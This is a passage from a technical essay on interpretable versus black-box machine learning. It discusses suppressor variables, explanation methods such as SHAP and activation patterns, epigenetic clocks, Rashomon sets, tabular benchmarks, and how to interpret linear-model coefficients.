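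In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021), a computer scientist at New York University, thinks the network was hardly necessary. By his count, only two of the project's eleven steps involved machine learning. The problem had twelve inputs, three of them relevant, and millions of examples, so he argues that conventional statistics or a support vector machine would have suited it better than a network with 200,000 parameters. He also objects to the phrase "guiding intuition", because he thinks the mathematicians learned from the network only that a pattern held some percentage of the time and which features it mostly depended on.

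Davis is probably right that a simpler method would have worked, but a linear regression on the raw inputs might not have. If μ = a + bi, the slope is λa/(a² + b²), so a larger λ raises the slope when a is positive and lowers it when a is negative. In data with equal numbers of knots and their mirror images, these effects would cancel, and the regression would give λ a weight near zero. A random forest or a support vector machine could find the pattern, but people would have to explain those afterwards too. Davis's objection is therefore stronger against neural networks than against Breiman's strategy.

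Davies and colleagues had noted that traditional methods can recover simple relationships, and claimed that their method had an advantage mainly for complicated ones. Geordie Williamson, one of the mathematicians on the project, later offered a similarly modest defence in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023). He argues that deep learning helps most with the intuitive parts of the work, such as spotting patterns and guessing where counterexamples might lie.

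Davis accepts that the network contributed much more to the project's other result, which concerns symmetry. The inputs there were graphs made of points and arrows, some with 362,880 points. An explanation of the trained model showed that certain arrows mattered unexpectedly often, and this led to another theorem. The black box was hardest to replace in this case, where the inputs weren't named features and a simple model had no short list of meaningful variables to use.

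### Two genes and the size of heart cells

Outside mathematics, the check has to be an experiment. A recent example is *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), a study of why some people have thicker heart muscle than others. Epistasis is an interaction between genetic variants. Standard genetic studies test variants one at a time with a linear model, so they can miss a variant that matters mainly in combination with others.

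In their preprint, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023) used heart scans and genetic data from 29,661 people in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. A neural network outlined the heart muscle in each scan so that they could estimate its mass. They used standard tests to check 15 million genetic variants one at a time and kept 1,405. They then trained a form of random forest to tell people with very heavy heart muscle from people with very light heart muscle. To explain the forest, they looked for variants that kept appearing together on the same path through its trees. They kept only results that held up under three definitions of "heavy" and "light".

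Three pairs of locations in the genome passed. All three involved the gene CCDC141, and one also involved IGF1R. No variant linked to IGF1R had reached statistical significance in the one-at-a-time tests, so an analyst who read only those results would probably have overlooked it.

The researchers then grew heart muscle cells from the stem cells of a healthy person and a patient with an inherited heart-thickening disease. They silenced the genes separately and together, and measured how much the typical cell shrank.

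| Genes silenced | Healthy cells | Diseased cells |
|---|---|---|
| IGF1R | 6.6% | 5.3% |
| CCDC141 | no effect | 3.2% |
| Both | 9.3% | 8.5% |

In healthy cells, silencing CCDC141 had no effect by itself but increased the effect of silencing IGF1R, as an interaction would. In diseased cells, the separate effects, 5.3 and 3.2, add up to 8.5. Wang and colleagues report a statistically significant interaction there too, but it isn't visible in these medians. They also found an interaction between CCDC141 and TTN. They didn't silence IGF1R and TTN together.

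As in the knot project, the team needed inputs it could interpret. Each variant has a known position, so the team could link it to a gene and silence that gene. They used the forest to find candidate combinations of variants, which they couldn't have got from a model that only adds up separate effects.

But the forest predicted poorly. It put people in the right group only 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, though it was the best method the team tried. Breiman had told Efron that nobody should put much faith in the causes suggested by a model that barely beats a baseline. By that standard, the researchers should have distrusted the forest's suggestion until the experiment gave them good reason to believe it.

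The experiment also doesn't show how good the forest was at choosing genes. The controls were cells treated with scrambled RNA, which silences nothing, rather than cells with other pairs of heart genes silenced. CCDC141 and TTN already had known links to heart mass, so an expert might have picked them without a forest. Stanford Medicine (2026) says the study established epistasis as "a key driver of cardiac hypertrophy". The cell experiments show that changing these genes changes the size of heart cells, but they don't show how much of the difference between people's hearts comes from interactions between genes, and a forest that is right 55 percent of the time can't show that either.

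## The case that neither kind of model explains without knowledge of how the data arose

Rudin and Breiman disagree about which model to fit, but both expect scientists to learn something from the features a good model relies on. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, think this expectation is often wrong. They argue that an excellent model can rely heavily on a feature that carries no information about the outcome, and that nobody can recognize such a feature from the model alone. Their argument applies to a two-term formula as much as to a neural network.

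They list three things people want from explanations: to find faults in a model or its data, to discover scientific relationships, and to decide what to change in the world. They say all three require knowledge of the data-generating process, which current methods for scoring features don't supply.

### A feature that cancels noise

Suppose a scientist wants to know s, but the instrument that measures it also picks up unrelated noise, d. Another instrument picks up only the noise. The scientist then has two features:

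x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting one from the other gives a perfect prediction:

x₁ − x₂ = (s + d) − d = s

The weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ counts for as much as x₁. Yet s and d are independent, which means that x₂ on its own is useless for predicting s. If s and d are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, there are four possible cases:

| s | d | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
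| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Whether x₂ is 1 or −1, s is equally likely to be 1 or −1. But when x₁ is 0, which happens half the time, s could still be either value, and x₂ determines which. This makes x₂ a suppressor variable.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a hypothetical example from brain recordings. A model might detect epilepsy from seizure activity in one region and use a probe in an unaffected region to subtract noise recorded in both. A method that scores the features could then highlight both regions, and a neurologist might look for disease in the healthy one.

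Haufe and colleagues' own illustration is a disease that depends on blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. Suppose that healthy pressure is 95 + 0.5 × age, which is 110 at age 30 and 130 at age 70. A reading of 130 is then 20 too high for the younger person and normal for the older one. A good model would use this formula:

excess pressure = pressure − 0.5 × age − 95

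Age has a negative weight because the model uses it only to estimate how much of the reading is normal. A careless reader could wrongly conclude from the weight that getting older protects people from the disease.

The weights alone don't show when this is happening. Savings equal income minus spending, a formula with the same weights as x₁ − x₂, 1 and −1. If income and spending vary independently, each carries information about savings. Only the relationship between the features in the data shows that spending matters in a way that x₂ doesn't.

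### A minimum standard for importance scores

Haufe and colleagues want methods to have the statistical association property, which means marking a feature as important only if that feature by itself is statistically associated with the target. They regard the property as necessary but not sufficient, because a feature can be associated with the target without causing it.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived the scores that popular methods give in a slightly more general version of the noise example. In the four-case version above, the scores are as follows:

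| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the formula | 1 | −1 |
| Slope of the partial dependence curve | 1 | −1 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling the feature | 4 | 2 |
| Rise in squared error after setting its weight to 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP, other readings drawn from all cases | 0 | 1 |
| SHAP, other readings drawn from matching cases | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When x₁ is 0, x₂ is −1 and the prediction is 1, one version of SHAP gives all the credit to the feature that is useless by itself.

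Haufe and colleagues' list of failing methods also includes LIME and several techniques for neural networks, such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change in the inputs that would alter a prediction, fail too. One could lead someone to change x₂, which would alter the model's output but not s.

Some methods give x₂ a score of zero. One averages the model's predictions over all cases that share a value of the feature. Whether x₂ is 1 or −1, the predictions are 1 and −1, which average 0.

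Keeping only the features with the highest scores doesn't reliably remove suppressors. Wilming and colleagues point out that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. With only two features, this depends on the units, because the informative feature always has the larger weight once both have the same spread. But in a model with many features, a strong suppressor can still outrank a weak feature that is related to the target.

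This proves that suppressors can mislead people, but it doesn't show how often they do. Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are common in real datasets, but their evidence is mainly constructed examples and artificial data, where researchers know the right answer. Real suppressors will often also have some association with the target, and Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what score such a feature should get.

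### Why the usual check doesn't help

Researchers often test an importance score by removing the feature and seeing whether the predictions get worse. If they do, the researchers call the score "faithful" to the model. In the noise example, a model with both features is never wrong. Without x₂, the best possible model uses x₁ when it is 2 or −2 and guesses when it is 0, which gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. So a method that gives x₂ a high score passes the test and looks correct.

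The test shows that good predictions depend on x₂, but not whether x₂ carries information about s or cancels noise in x₁. Predicting from x₂ alone would distinguish the two here, since those predictions would be wrong half the time. Breiman's hepatitis models that used only ascites beat the baseline, so ascites can't be a pure suppressor, whatever its shuffling score.

Haufe and colleagues extend their criticism to interpretable models. The formula x₁ − x₂ is about as readable as a model can be, and its weights are stable because it is the only linear formula that predicts perfectly. They argue that the usual way of reading linear models and GAMs, like many post-hoc methods, assumes that the features are independent. They concede that a short formula helps by leaving fewer features to investigate. But a search for a short, accurate formula may keep a suppressor, since dropping it makes the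 predictions worse.

### From weights to activation patterns

Haufe and several others proposed a remedy for linear models in 2014. A weight shows how to calculate the output from the features. Their activation pattern instead shows how much each feature tends to change when the output rises by one unit:

a = Σw / Var(ŷ)

Here w is the list of weights, ŷ is the model's output and Var(ŷ) is its variance. The covariance matrix Σ gives each feature's variance and how much each pair of features varies together.

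In the noise example, s and d each have a variance of 1, so x₁ has a variance of 2 and x₂ has a variance of 1. Their covariance is 1 because they share d. The output equals s, so its variance is 1.

x₁: (2 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 1

x₂: (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 1 = 0

The pattern is (1, 0), so the suppressor's entry is zero. For savings, if income and spending are independent and each has a variance of 1, the same calculation gives (0.5, −0.5). The method distinguishes two formulas with identical weights because it also uses the covariances.

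Using the pattern means assuming that each feature is linearly related to the output and that whatever else is in the features is noise unrelated to the output. It also means using the output in place of the target, so if the model predicts badly, the pattern may reveal little about the target. Neuroscientists now use the method routinely. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but uses only the size of each value because arbitrary choices, such as how the researchers label the classes, can affect the sign.

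Some features matter only in combination. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method that satisfies the statistical association property cannot mark either one as important. A geneticist looking for interactions, as Wang and colleagues were in their study of heart muscle, could miss a pair of genes like this.

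Gjølbye and colleagues have a partial answer. Their method fits a simple linear model around one case and calculates an activation pattern from nearby data. They tested it on artificial data in which two features matter only together and a third is a suppressor. The method gave the suppressor a score of almost zero, while LIME and SHAP did not. In theory, it also assigns importance to the other two features, even though neither is associated with the target on its own. That result seems right and suggests that the one-feature definition is too narrow.

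### What the remedy leaves out about causes

An activation pattern can't distinguish a cause from a symptom, because both rise and fall with the target. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that scientists need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Their example is a blood test for diabetes on patients who have ignored the instruction to skip breakfast:

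glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + random variation

Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no effect on who has it. But if a patient's glucose is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 99 percent after a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, 21 percent after 60 units and less than 0.1 percent after 100. A large breakfast explains the high reading, so diabetes becomes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values therefore count carbohydrate as evidence against diabetes. This is useful for diagnosis, but if read as a causal claim, it would mean that a large breakfast prevents the disease.

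Martin and Haufe calculate instead what would happen if someone set the other features by force. If a technician could fix everyone's glucose at 130, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so knowing what a patient ate would not help identify diabetes. Carbohydrate then gets a score of zero, and its usefulness in interpreting the glucose reading counts towards the score for glucose.

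Someone must supply the causal graph or infer it under strong assumptions, and the method assumes that no hidden variable influences several of the others. Even with the right graph, a high score doesn't identify a cause. In this example, the method attributes the prediction entirely to glucose, but glucose is high because the patient has diabetes.

### Clocks that predict age without explaining ageing

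Epigenetic clocks are accurate linear models whose weights reveal little about causes. Methyl groups are chemical tags on DNA that become more or less common with age at many places in the genome, called CpG sites. To estimate a person's age, a clock takes the share of their DNA that carries the tag at each of several hundred sites, multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. Each site has a catalogue number and a known position, so the inputs are named, but biologists often don't know what a tag at a given site does.

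The best-known clock, by the geneticist Steve Horvath, uses 353 sites. According to *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age*, its estimates have a correlation of 0.96 with real age, and people whose estimated age exceeds their real age are more likely to die. The clock predicts calendar age, which no change in DNA can alter, so its weights can't be read as a list of what makes people age. Most of its sites probably do change with age, and so would have the association that Haufe and colleagues require, but that association doesn't show whether the changes damage the body.

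In *Causality-Enriched Epigenetic Age Uncouples Damage and Adaptation*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) used Mendelian randomization to look for methylation sites that affect ageing. People inherit genetic variants from their parents more or less at random, and some variants raise or lower methylation at a particular site. If people with such a variant also live longer or shorter lives, in proportion to its effect on methylation, that is evidence that the methylation affects lifespan. The team tested 420,509 sites against eight measures of healthy ageing, such as lifespan and frailty, and found thousands that may be causes.

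None of the existing clocks tested contained significantly more of these sites than chance would produce. The table of possible causal sites lists only four from Horvath's clock. One of these, cg09509673, has a small positive weight, so more methylation there raises the clock's estimate of a person's age. Yet the genetic evidence suggests that methylation at this site lengthens life. The methylation seems to be a helpful response that becomes stronger with age, so it would be a mistake to interpret the positive weight as a sign of harm.

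Ying and colleagues then built new clocks from the possible causal sites. The more they forced a clock to favour sites with strong causal evidence, the worse it predicted age. They also separated changes that seem harmful from changes that seem protective and built a clock from each group, each using about a thousand sites. Among more than 4,600 people, those who looked old for their age on the harmful clock were more likely to die during the study, while those who looked old on the protective clock were less likely to. Both clocks are linear models trained to predict age, and the researchers needed genetic evidence from outside the clocks to separate them.

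That evidence isn't conclusive. It relies on each variant affecting ageing only through methylation at the site in question, which is hard to check. Neighbouring sites also tend to change together, so Ying and colleagues think many of their sites only mark a region that matters. The methylation data came from blood, and two members of the team have applied for a patent related to the work.

A more direct test is to change the methylation. In *Epigenetic editing at individual age-associated CpGs affects the genome-wide epigenetic aging landscape*, Liesenfelder, Elsafi Mabrouk and colleagues (2025) used a gene-editing tool to add methyl groups at chosen sites in human cells. When they targeted one region in a laboratory cell line, thousands of other sites also changed, especially ones that normally gain methylation with age. So a weight for the effect of one site "with the others held constant"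 may describe something that doesn't happen in a cell.

They also targeted five regions in human immune cells, and eight clocks then gave ages up to ten years higher. Part of that increase is automatic, because some of the clocks include the edited sites. The experiment shows that an intervention can change a clock's reading, but Liesenfelder and colleagues leave open whether the clocks reflect anything that affects how cells work. This matters because several trials of anti-ageing treatments have used clocks as their main outcome. According to *Epigenetic Age Acceleration and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers in Response to Weight‐Loss Dietary Interventions*, these trials assumed that the clocks measure causes of ageing. If that is wrong, a treatment could lower the reading without improving anyone's health.

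### Understanding a predictor for its own sake

The best reply to Haufe and colleagues is that people may have good reasons to understand a predictor even if it doesn't describe the natural process behind the data. A forensic scientist estimating the age of whoever left a bloodstain needs an accurate clock and needs to know when it fails, but doesn't need to know what causes ageing.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, distinguish features that influence a model's output from features related to the target, and want only the second kind to be called "important". But people who run a model also need to know what influences it. A hospital that uses the blood pressure formula has to record ages correctly, since a mistake of 20 years changes the result by 10 units. An engineer who saw the activation pattern (1,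 0) and removed x₂ to save money would ruin a perfect predictor, so the original weights are the better explanation for the engineer.

Haufe and colleagues agree that a developer who wants to delete unused features needs a list of everything the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve every purpose. But they object that such a list doesn't show why the model uses a feature, which people often need to know even when they only want to judge the model. For example, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be penalizing one sex, or it may be correcting for a test on which that sex scores lower for reasons unrelated to the job. The weight could be the same in both cases, but a regulator would want to treat them differently.

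The people reading a model often know how the data arose, which gives models with named features and a simple form an advantage that Haufe and colleagues underrate. A doctor who sees "pressure − 0.5 × age" and knows that healthy blood pressure rises with age can recognize the age term as a correction. The same doctor could learn much less from a random forest's importance score for age, which has no sign. The advantage shrinks when experts know little about the features. Anyone can read the 353 weights in Horvath's clock, but for most of the sites nobody knows enough biology to tell whether a weight reflects damage, a protective response or a correction for noise.

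## Whether a simple model predicts less well

Scientists can learn from a model only about the patterns it captures. Suppose that patients with a very low or very high body temperature die more often than the rest. A straight line fitted to their records could be almost flat, and anyone who read its weight would conclude that temperature hardly matters. A model with a curve for temperature would predict better and show the danger at both ends. Accurate predictions don't guarantee insight, though, as the epigenetic clocks show.

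Accuracy is important to the dispute between Rudin and Breiman. Scientists lose little by using readable models if these predict about as well as black boxes. But the weights of a readable model that predicts much worse describe only part of what is in the data, which was Breiman's complaint.

### From many good models to a simple one

Breiman treated the Rashomon effect, in which many different models predict about equally well, as a reason to distrust any single simple model. Rudin is more hopeful and concludes that when many different models are good, some of them are probably simple.

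Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned this idea into a theorem. They start with the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose error on the training data is close to the lowest achievable:

error of the model ≤ lowest error + θ

The analyst chooses the margin θ. If the best tree is wrong in 10 percent of cases and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree that is wrong in at most 11 percent.

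The more good models there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple. Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1 percent are good and 526 are simple. If the simple ones are scattered at random among the rest, the chance that at least one is good is 99.5 percent. If only 0.1 percent of the models are good, it takes about 5,156 simple ones to give the same chance.

Real simple models aren't a random sample, so the theorem relies on other conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model that makes almost the same predictions. The measure of error must also be smooth, so that models with almost the same predictions have almost the same error. Under these conditions, a large Rashomon set contains many simple models.

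The theorem gives no guarantee if the simple models are too crude. In the body-temperature example, no straight line comes near any of the good curves, however many there are. The guarantee depends mostly on the closeness condition, because a simple model that is close enough to the best complex one will be accurate whether or not other good models exist. A large Rashomon set helps mainly by allowing a rougher approximation.

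Semenova and colleagues admit that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest an indirect sign. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset without overfitting, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model.

### Why noise should help

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that many datasets have a large Rashomon set because of noise, meaning that cases with the same recorded features can have different outcomes. For instance, whether a released prisoner commits another crime may depend on finding a job, which nobody can record in advance. Their argument has four steps, each of which can fail.

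Noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, the variance of its errors is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If noise then reverses 20 percent of the outcomes at random, the model is wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26 percent of cases, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19. The argument doesn't apply where there is little noise.

When a model's errors vary more, its error on the training data is a less reliable estimate of its error on new cases. Semenova and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between the two. The main term of that limit grows with the square root of the ratio of variance to the number of cases. In this example the noise raises the term by 46 percent, but roughly doubling the number of cases would offset the increase. The argument is therefore weaker for large datasets.

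An analyst who notices the gap by testing on held-out data will choose a simpler type of model. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. But a simpler model can still be unreadable. The best number of trees in a boosted ensemble also fell with noise, yet the smaller ensemble may still be far too long to read. Analysts can also cope with noise by averaging hundreds of trees in a random forest, which makes the model harder to follow.

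The share of good models is larger among simpler models, because each extra level of a tree creates many more bad trees than good ones. The researchers proved this for trees under certain assumptions and observed the same trend in 19 datasets, some with trees and some with linear models. With so many good models left, an even simpler one may be among them. But "good" here means performing almost as well as the best model of the simpler type. Many almost flat lines would fit the body-temperature data about equally well, and all of them would miss the pattern.

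The researchers acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to the existence of many good models comes mostly from experiments. In one, they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, and the number of good small trees generally rose.

Rudin accepts that the effect may be weaker in problems with little noise. In image recognition, for example, a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and complex neural networks dominate such tasks. Laboratory data can also have little noise, and linear regression failed on one well-known set of reaction yields.

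### What counts as simple

The argument also depends on which models count as simple. Rudin includes optimized decision trees as well as the additive models she prefers to straight lines. The usual software, like the program that built the New York tree, picks the best single cut at each stage and never revises earlier cuts. If the outcome depends on whether two features match, neither feature helps by itself, so the program finds no useful first cut, even though a tree with two levels would predict perfectly. Newer programs search for the best tree as a whole, and Rudin says they can find accurate small trees within minutes even for large datasets. She thinks Breiman gave trees a B for prediction because he judged all trees by those his own software could find.

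Breiman had heard a similar argument from Bruce Hoadley, who worked for the credit-scoring company Fair, Isaac and wrote one of the comments printed with Breiman's paper. The company's scorecards split each feature into ranges, gave each range points and added them up. A scorecard is therefore an additive model with steps instead of smooth curves.

Hoadley had 36 features and found that all his models using 27 to 36 of them did equally well on the test data. He kept the 27-feature model, a scorecard with 162 weights. It slightly beat a neural network with 2,000 weights that another researcher at the company had already trained on the same data. Hoadley tried hard to add interactions, but none improved the predictions. He also had test data from one, two and three years later, and the scorecard beat a shorter, more traditional one on all three sets.

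This is good evidence that a black box can be unnecessary, but Hoadley said he couldn't promise the same result on every dataset, and he gave no figures for the margin. A lot of work had also gone into the inputs. Fair, Isaac typically turned raw bills and payments into features such as how often a customer had been more than two months late in the past six months. Hoadley suspected that some of these features stood in for interactions that the model left out. The model's accuracy also didn't make its individual weights informative, since only one of the 162 was statistically significant.

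Breiman replied that the company's method was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm.

### What an additive model gives up

In their September 2026 study of explanation methods, Selbæk and Hammer directly compared simple models with more complex ones. They trained random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, heart disease and concrete strength. They split each dataset at random 20 times, each time training on three quarters of the cases and testing on the rest. They also fitted a linear model and an additive model with smooth curves directly to the outcomes.

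For the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, they measured accuracy by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table also shows the predictors they rebuilt by adding up the effects in each explanation.

| Predictor | AUC |
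|---|---|
| Black box, average of the four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from accumulated local effects | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of cases, the average black box puts 83 in the wrong order, the additive model 100 and the linear model 117. The additive model therefore makes about 20 percent more mistakes than the average black box, and the gap would probably be wider if an analyst picked the best black box for each dataset.

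Selbæk and Hammer think these results count somewhat against Rudin. A scientist who uses a black box and explains it with SHAP keeps the extra accuracy, and the explanation conveys almost as much as the additive model would have. But for a scientist who mainly wants insight, the same results could favor the additive model, because it predicts at least as well as anything rebuilt from the explanations and its curves are exactly what it computes. Much of the black box's advantage probably comes from interactions between features, which none of these one-feature-at-a-time explanations can show.

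### Larger comparisons

Two public leaderboards cover many more datasets. *TabArena* (2025) introduced one with 51, and the newer BeyondArena has 142. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for both as of late October 2026. One measure is improvability (lower is better), the average percentage by which a method's error would fall if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

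| Model on TabArena | Improvability (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear model | 33.8 |
| Random forest | 22.7 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 20.6 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 17.1 |
| Best tabular foundation model (LimiX-2) | 3.3 |

The explainable boosting machine is an additive model with a few terms for pairs of features, like the one that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. The machine predicted slightly better than the random forest, so scientists who choose a forest for its accuracy may be giving up readability without gaining any accuracy. Boosted trees predicted better than both, but only by a small margin.

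These percentages look larger than the differences in AUC partly because they are shares of the remaining error. *Position* (2026) notes that TabArena scores yes-or-no predictions by AUC. The gap that Selbæk and Hammer found for additive models, 0.900 against 0.917, would count as an improvability of 17 percent because closing it removes that share of the error.

Other recent comparisons also find additive models close to boosted trees. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.9094 on 24 real datasets and the explainable boosting machine had 0.9080. The paper's own models, which use fewer and simpler rules, were 0.006 to 0.014 behind the leading methods on average. An additive model with dozens of graphs won't fit on Rudin's index card, and simplifying it to fit may reduce its accuracy.

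Linear models lag furthest behind random forests when the outcome is a number. On BeyondArena's 44 datasets of that kind, linear models had an improvability of 24.5 percent, compared with 14.4 percent for forests. On the 98 classification datasets, the figures were 31.0 and 27.6 percent. Linear models beat forests on the classification datasets by a version of average rank that rewards high placings, which suggests that they did very well on some of them.

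*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula of any shape, did best on numerical outcomes. If a linear model predicts such an outcome badly, a scientist can therefore try these readable alternatives before turning to a black box.

The largest gap is between tabular foundation models and everything else. These are large neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies a new table in which some outcomes are known, and the model predicts the rest without further training. In TabArena's 2025 results, which predate the latest of these models, boosted trees had an improvability of 8.3 percent and the explainable boosting machine 14.4 percent. Both figures have since risen because the best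 methods have improved. The top-ranked foundation model is still changing, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026), from November, ranks a newer version of LimiX-2 first.

In July 2025 Rudin wrote that complex neural networks hadn't made progress on many noisy problems because they couldn't. That is now hard to believe about tabular data in general. The leaderboards don't sort datasets by noise, though, so it may still be true of the noisiest ones. The new foundation models are also even harder to interpret than a forest of decision trees. A foundation model's weights are the same for every table, so nobody can learn what it found in a particular table by inspecting them.

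Scientists can, however, use a foundation model to improve a readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that finds important interactions in a foundation model and adds four of them to an explainable boosting machine. On a collection of datasets with numerical outcomes, the resulting model ranked above XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees. Breiman recommended a similar approach, but here the scientist ends up with a model that people can read.

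### Predictions for a new place

Most of these tests compare models on cases from the same source as the training data. A scientist may need predictions for a different hospital or a later decade, and simpler models can have an advantage there. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (Lin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified case in which the linear part of a relationship stays the same everywhere but the rest can change.

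Suppose a nonlinear effect adds 10 units to some patients' risk at the hospital that supplied the training data. A flexible model learns the effect and a linear model leaves it out. If the effect is only 4 units at another hospital, the flexible model is off by 6 and the linear model by 4. If it is 7 units, the flexible model is off by 3 and the linear model by 7. So the linear model does better when the effect at the new hospital is less than half as large as in the training data. It has no such advantage if the linear part changes too.

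Lin and colleagues show that this can happen, but not how often. BeyondArena includes 39 datasets that aren't split randomly and instead test models on, for example, later periods or new groups. Its overall figures combine these with 103 randomly split datasets, so they don't show whether linear models catch up when conditions change. Anyone who plans to use a model at a new hospital or on a new chemical compound needs to test it on kinds of cases absent from the training data (an out-of-distribution test).

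## What the coefficients of a linear model show

Each coefficient in a linear model gives the change in the prediction when one feature rises by one unit and the other features in the model stay the same. Readers often forget that the other features must stay the same, which leads to many misreadings.

### A formula for wages

A tutorial from a popular machine-learning library, scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, uses a 1985 survey of 534 American workers. It fits a linear model that predicts the logarithm of a worker's hourly wage from education, experience, age and seven other features. Four of the coefficients are:

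| Feature | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Coefficient × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in a union | −0.117 | 0.38 | −0.045 |
| Education (years) | 0.0547 | 2.6 | 0.143 |
| Experience (years) | 0.0350 | 12.4 | 0.433 |
| Age (years) | −0.0309 | 11.7 | −0.362 |

The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the tutorial is mistaken when it describes the coefficients as dollars per hour. Each extra year of education adds 0.0547 to the logarithm, which raises the predicted wage by 13 percent.

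The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its feature. If the survey had recorded education in months instead of years, the coefficient would be one-twelfth as large and the predictions would be the same. Union membership has the largest coefficient in the table partly because it can change only from 0 to 1, while age varies over decades. To make coefficients comparable, analysts usually standardise the features by measuring each in standard deviations from its average. This multiplies each coefficient by its feature's standard deviation. The last column shows the results, and education's value there is three times that of union membership.

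Standardised coefficients depend on who is in the sample. In a survey of graduates whose education had a standard deviation of one year, the coefficient for education would fall from 0.143 to 0.055, even if an extra year of education was associated with the same rise in wages as before.

Age has a negative coefficient, although older workers in the survey tend to earn more. In every row the tutorial displays, experience equals age minus years of education minus six, and the averages for the whole survey fit the same rule almost exactly. Whoever compiled the data apparently calculated experience from age and education. The coefficient for age therefore describes a worker who gets a year older without gaining education or experience, which the rule makes impossible.

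The formula's predictions are more sensible for changes that can happen, and they are far below 13 percent. A worker who gets a year older with the same education also gains a year of experience, so the coefficients on age and experience nearly cancel and the predicted wage rises by 1 percent. A worker with one more year of education than someone of the same age has one year less experience, and the model predicts a wage about 5 percent higher.

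The choice of features matters for the same reason. If we replace age in the formula with education + experience + 6, the predictions hardly change, but the coefficient for education falls from 0.0547 to 0.0238. An extra year of education now seems to be worth less than 6 percent. Both formulas are correct, but they hold different features constant.

### Two nearly identical features

Strong correlation among features is called multicollinearity, and a small example shows what it does to the weights. Suppose two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. Their correlations with the target, which is also standardised, are 0.60 and 0.55. Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear regression, gives the weights

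w = C⁻¹R

where R is the list of correlations with the target, and C is the matrix of correlations among the features. Here C has 1s on its diagonal and r = 0.95 in the other two places. Inverting it gives

w₁ = (R₁ − rR₂) / (1 − r²) = (0.60 − 0.95 × 0.55) / 0.0975 = 0.79

w₂ = (R₂ − rR₁) / (1 − r²) = (0.55 − 0.95 × 0.60) / 0.0975 = −0.21

The second feature rises with the target but gets a negative weight because least squares uses only the part of each feature that the other can't predict. Given the first feature, the best guess for the second is 0.95 times the first. Subtracting that guess leaves a remainder with a variance of 0.0975, less than a tenth of the original. This remainder falls slightly as the target rises, with a covariance of −0.02, so the second feature's weight is −0.02 / 0.0975, or about −0.21.

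So the negative weight correctly shows that, among cases with the same value of the first feature, those with more of the second tend to have a lower target. The second feature could be cancelling noise in the first, as a suppressor variable does. In any case, it barely affects the predictions, because the first feature alone accounts for 36.0 percent of the variation in the target and the two together account for 36.4 percent.

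### Wider error bars

Correlated features also make weights less certain. To measure this, an analyst predicts one feature from all the others and notes the share of its variation, R², that they account for. The variance inflation factor, or VIF, is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

The variance of the feature's weight from one sample to another is at least roughly

(unexplained variance of the target / number of cases) × VIF

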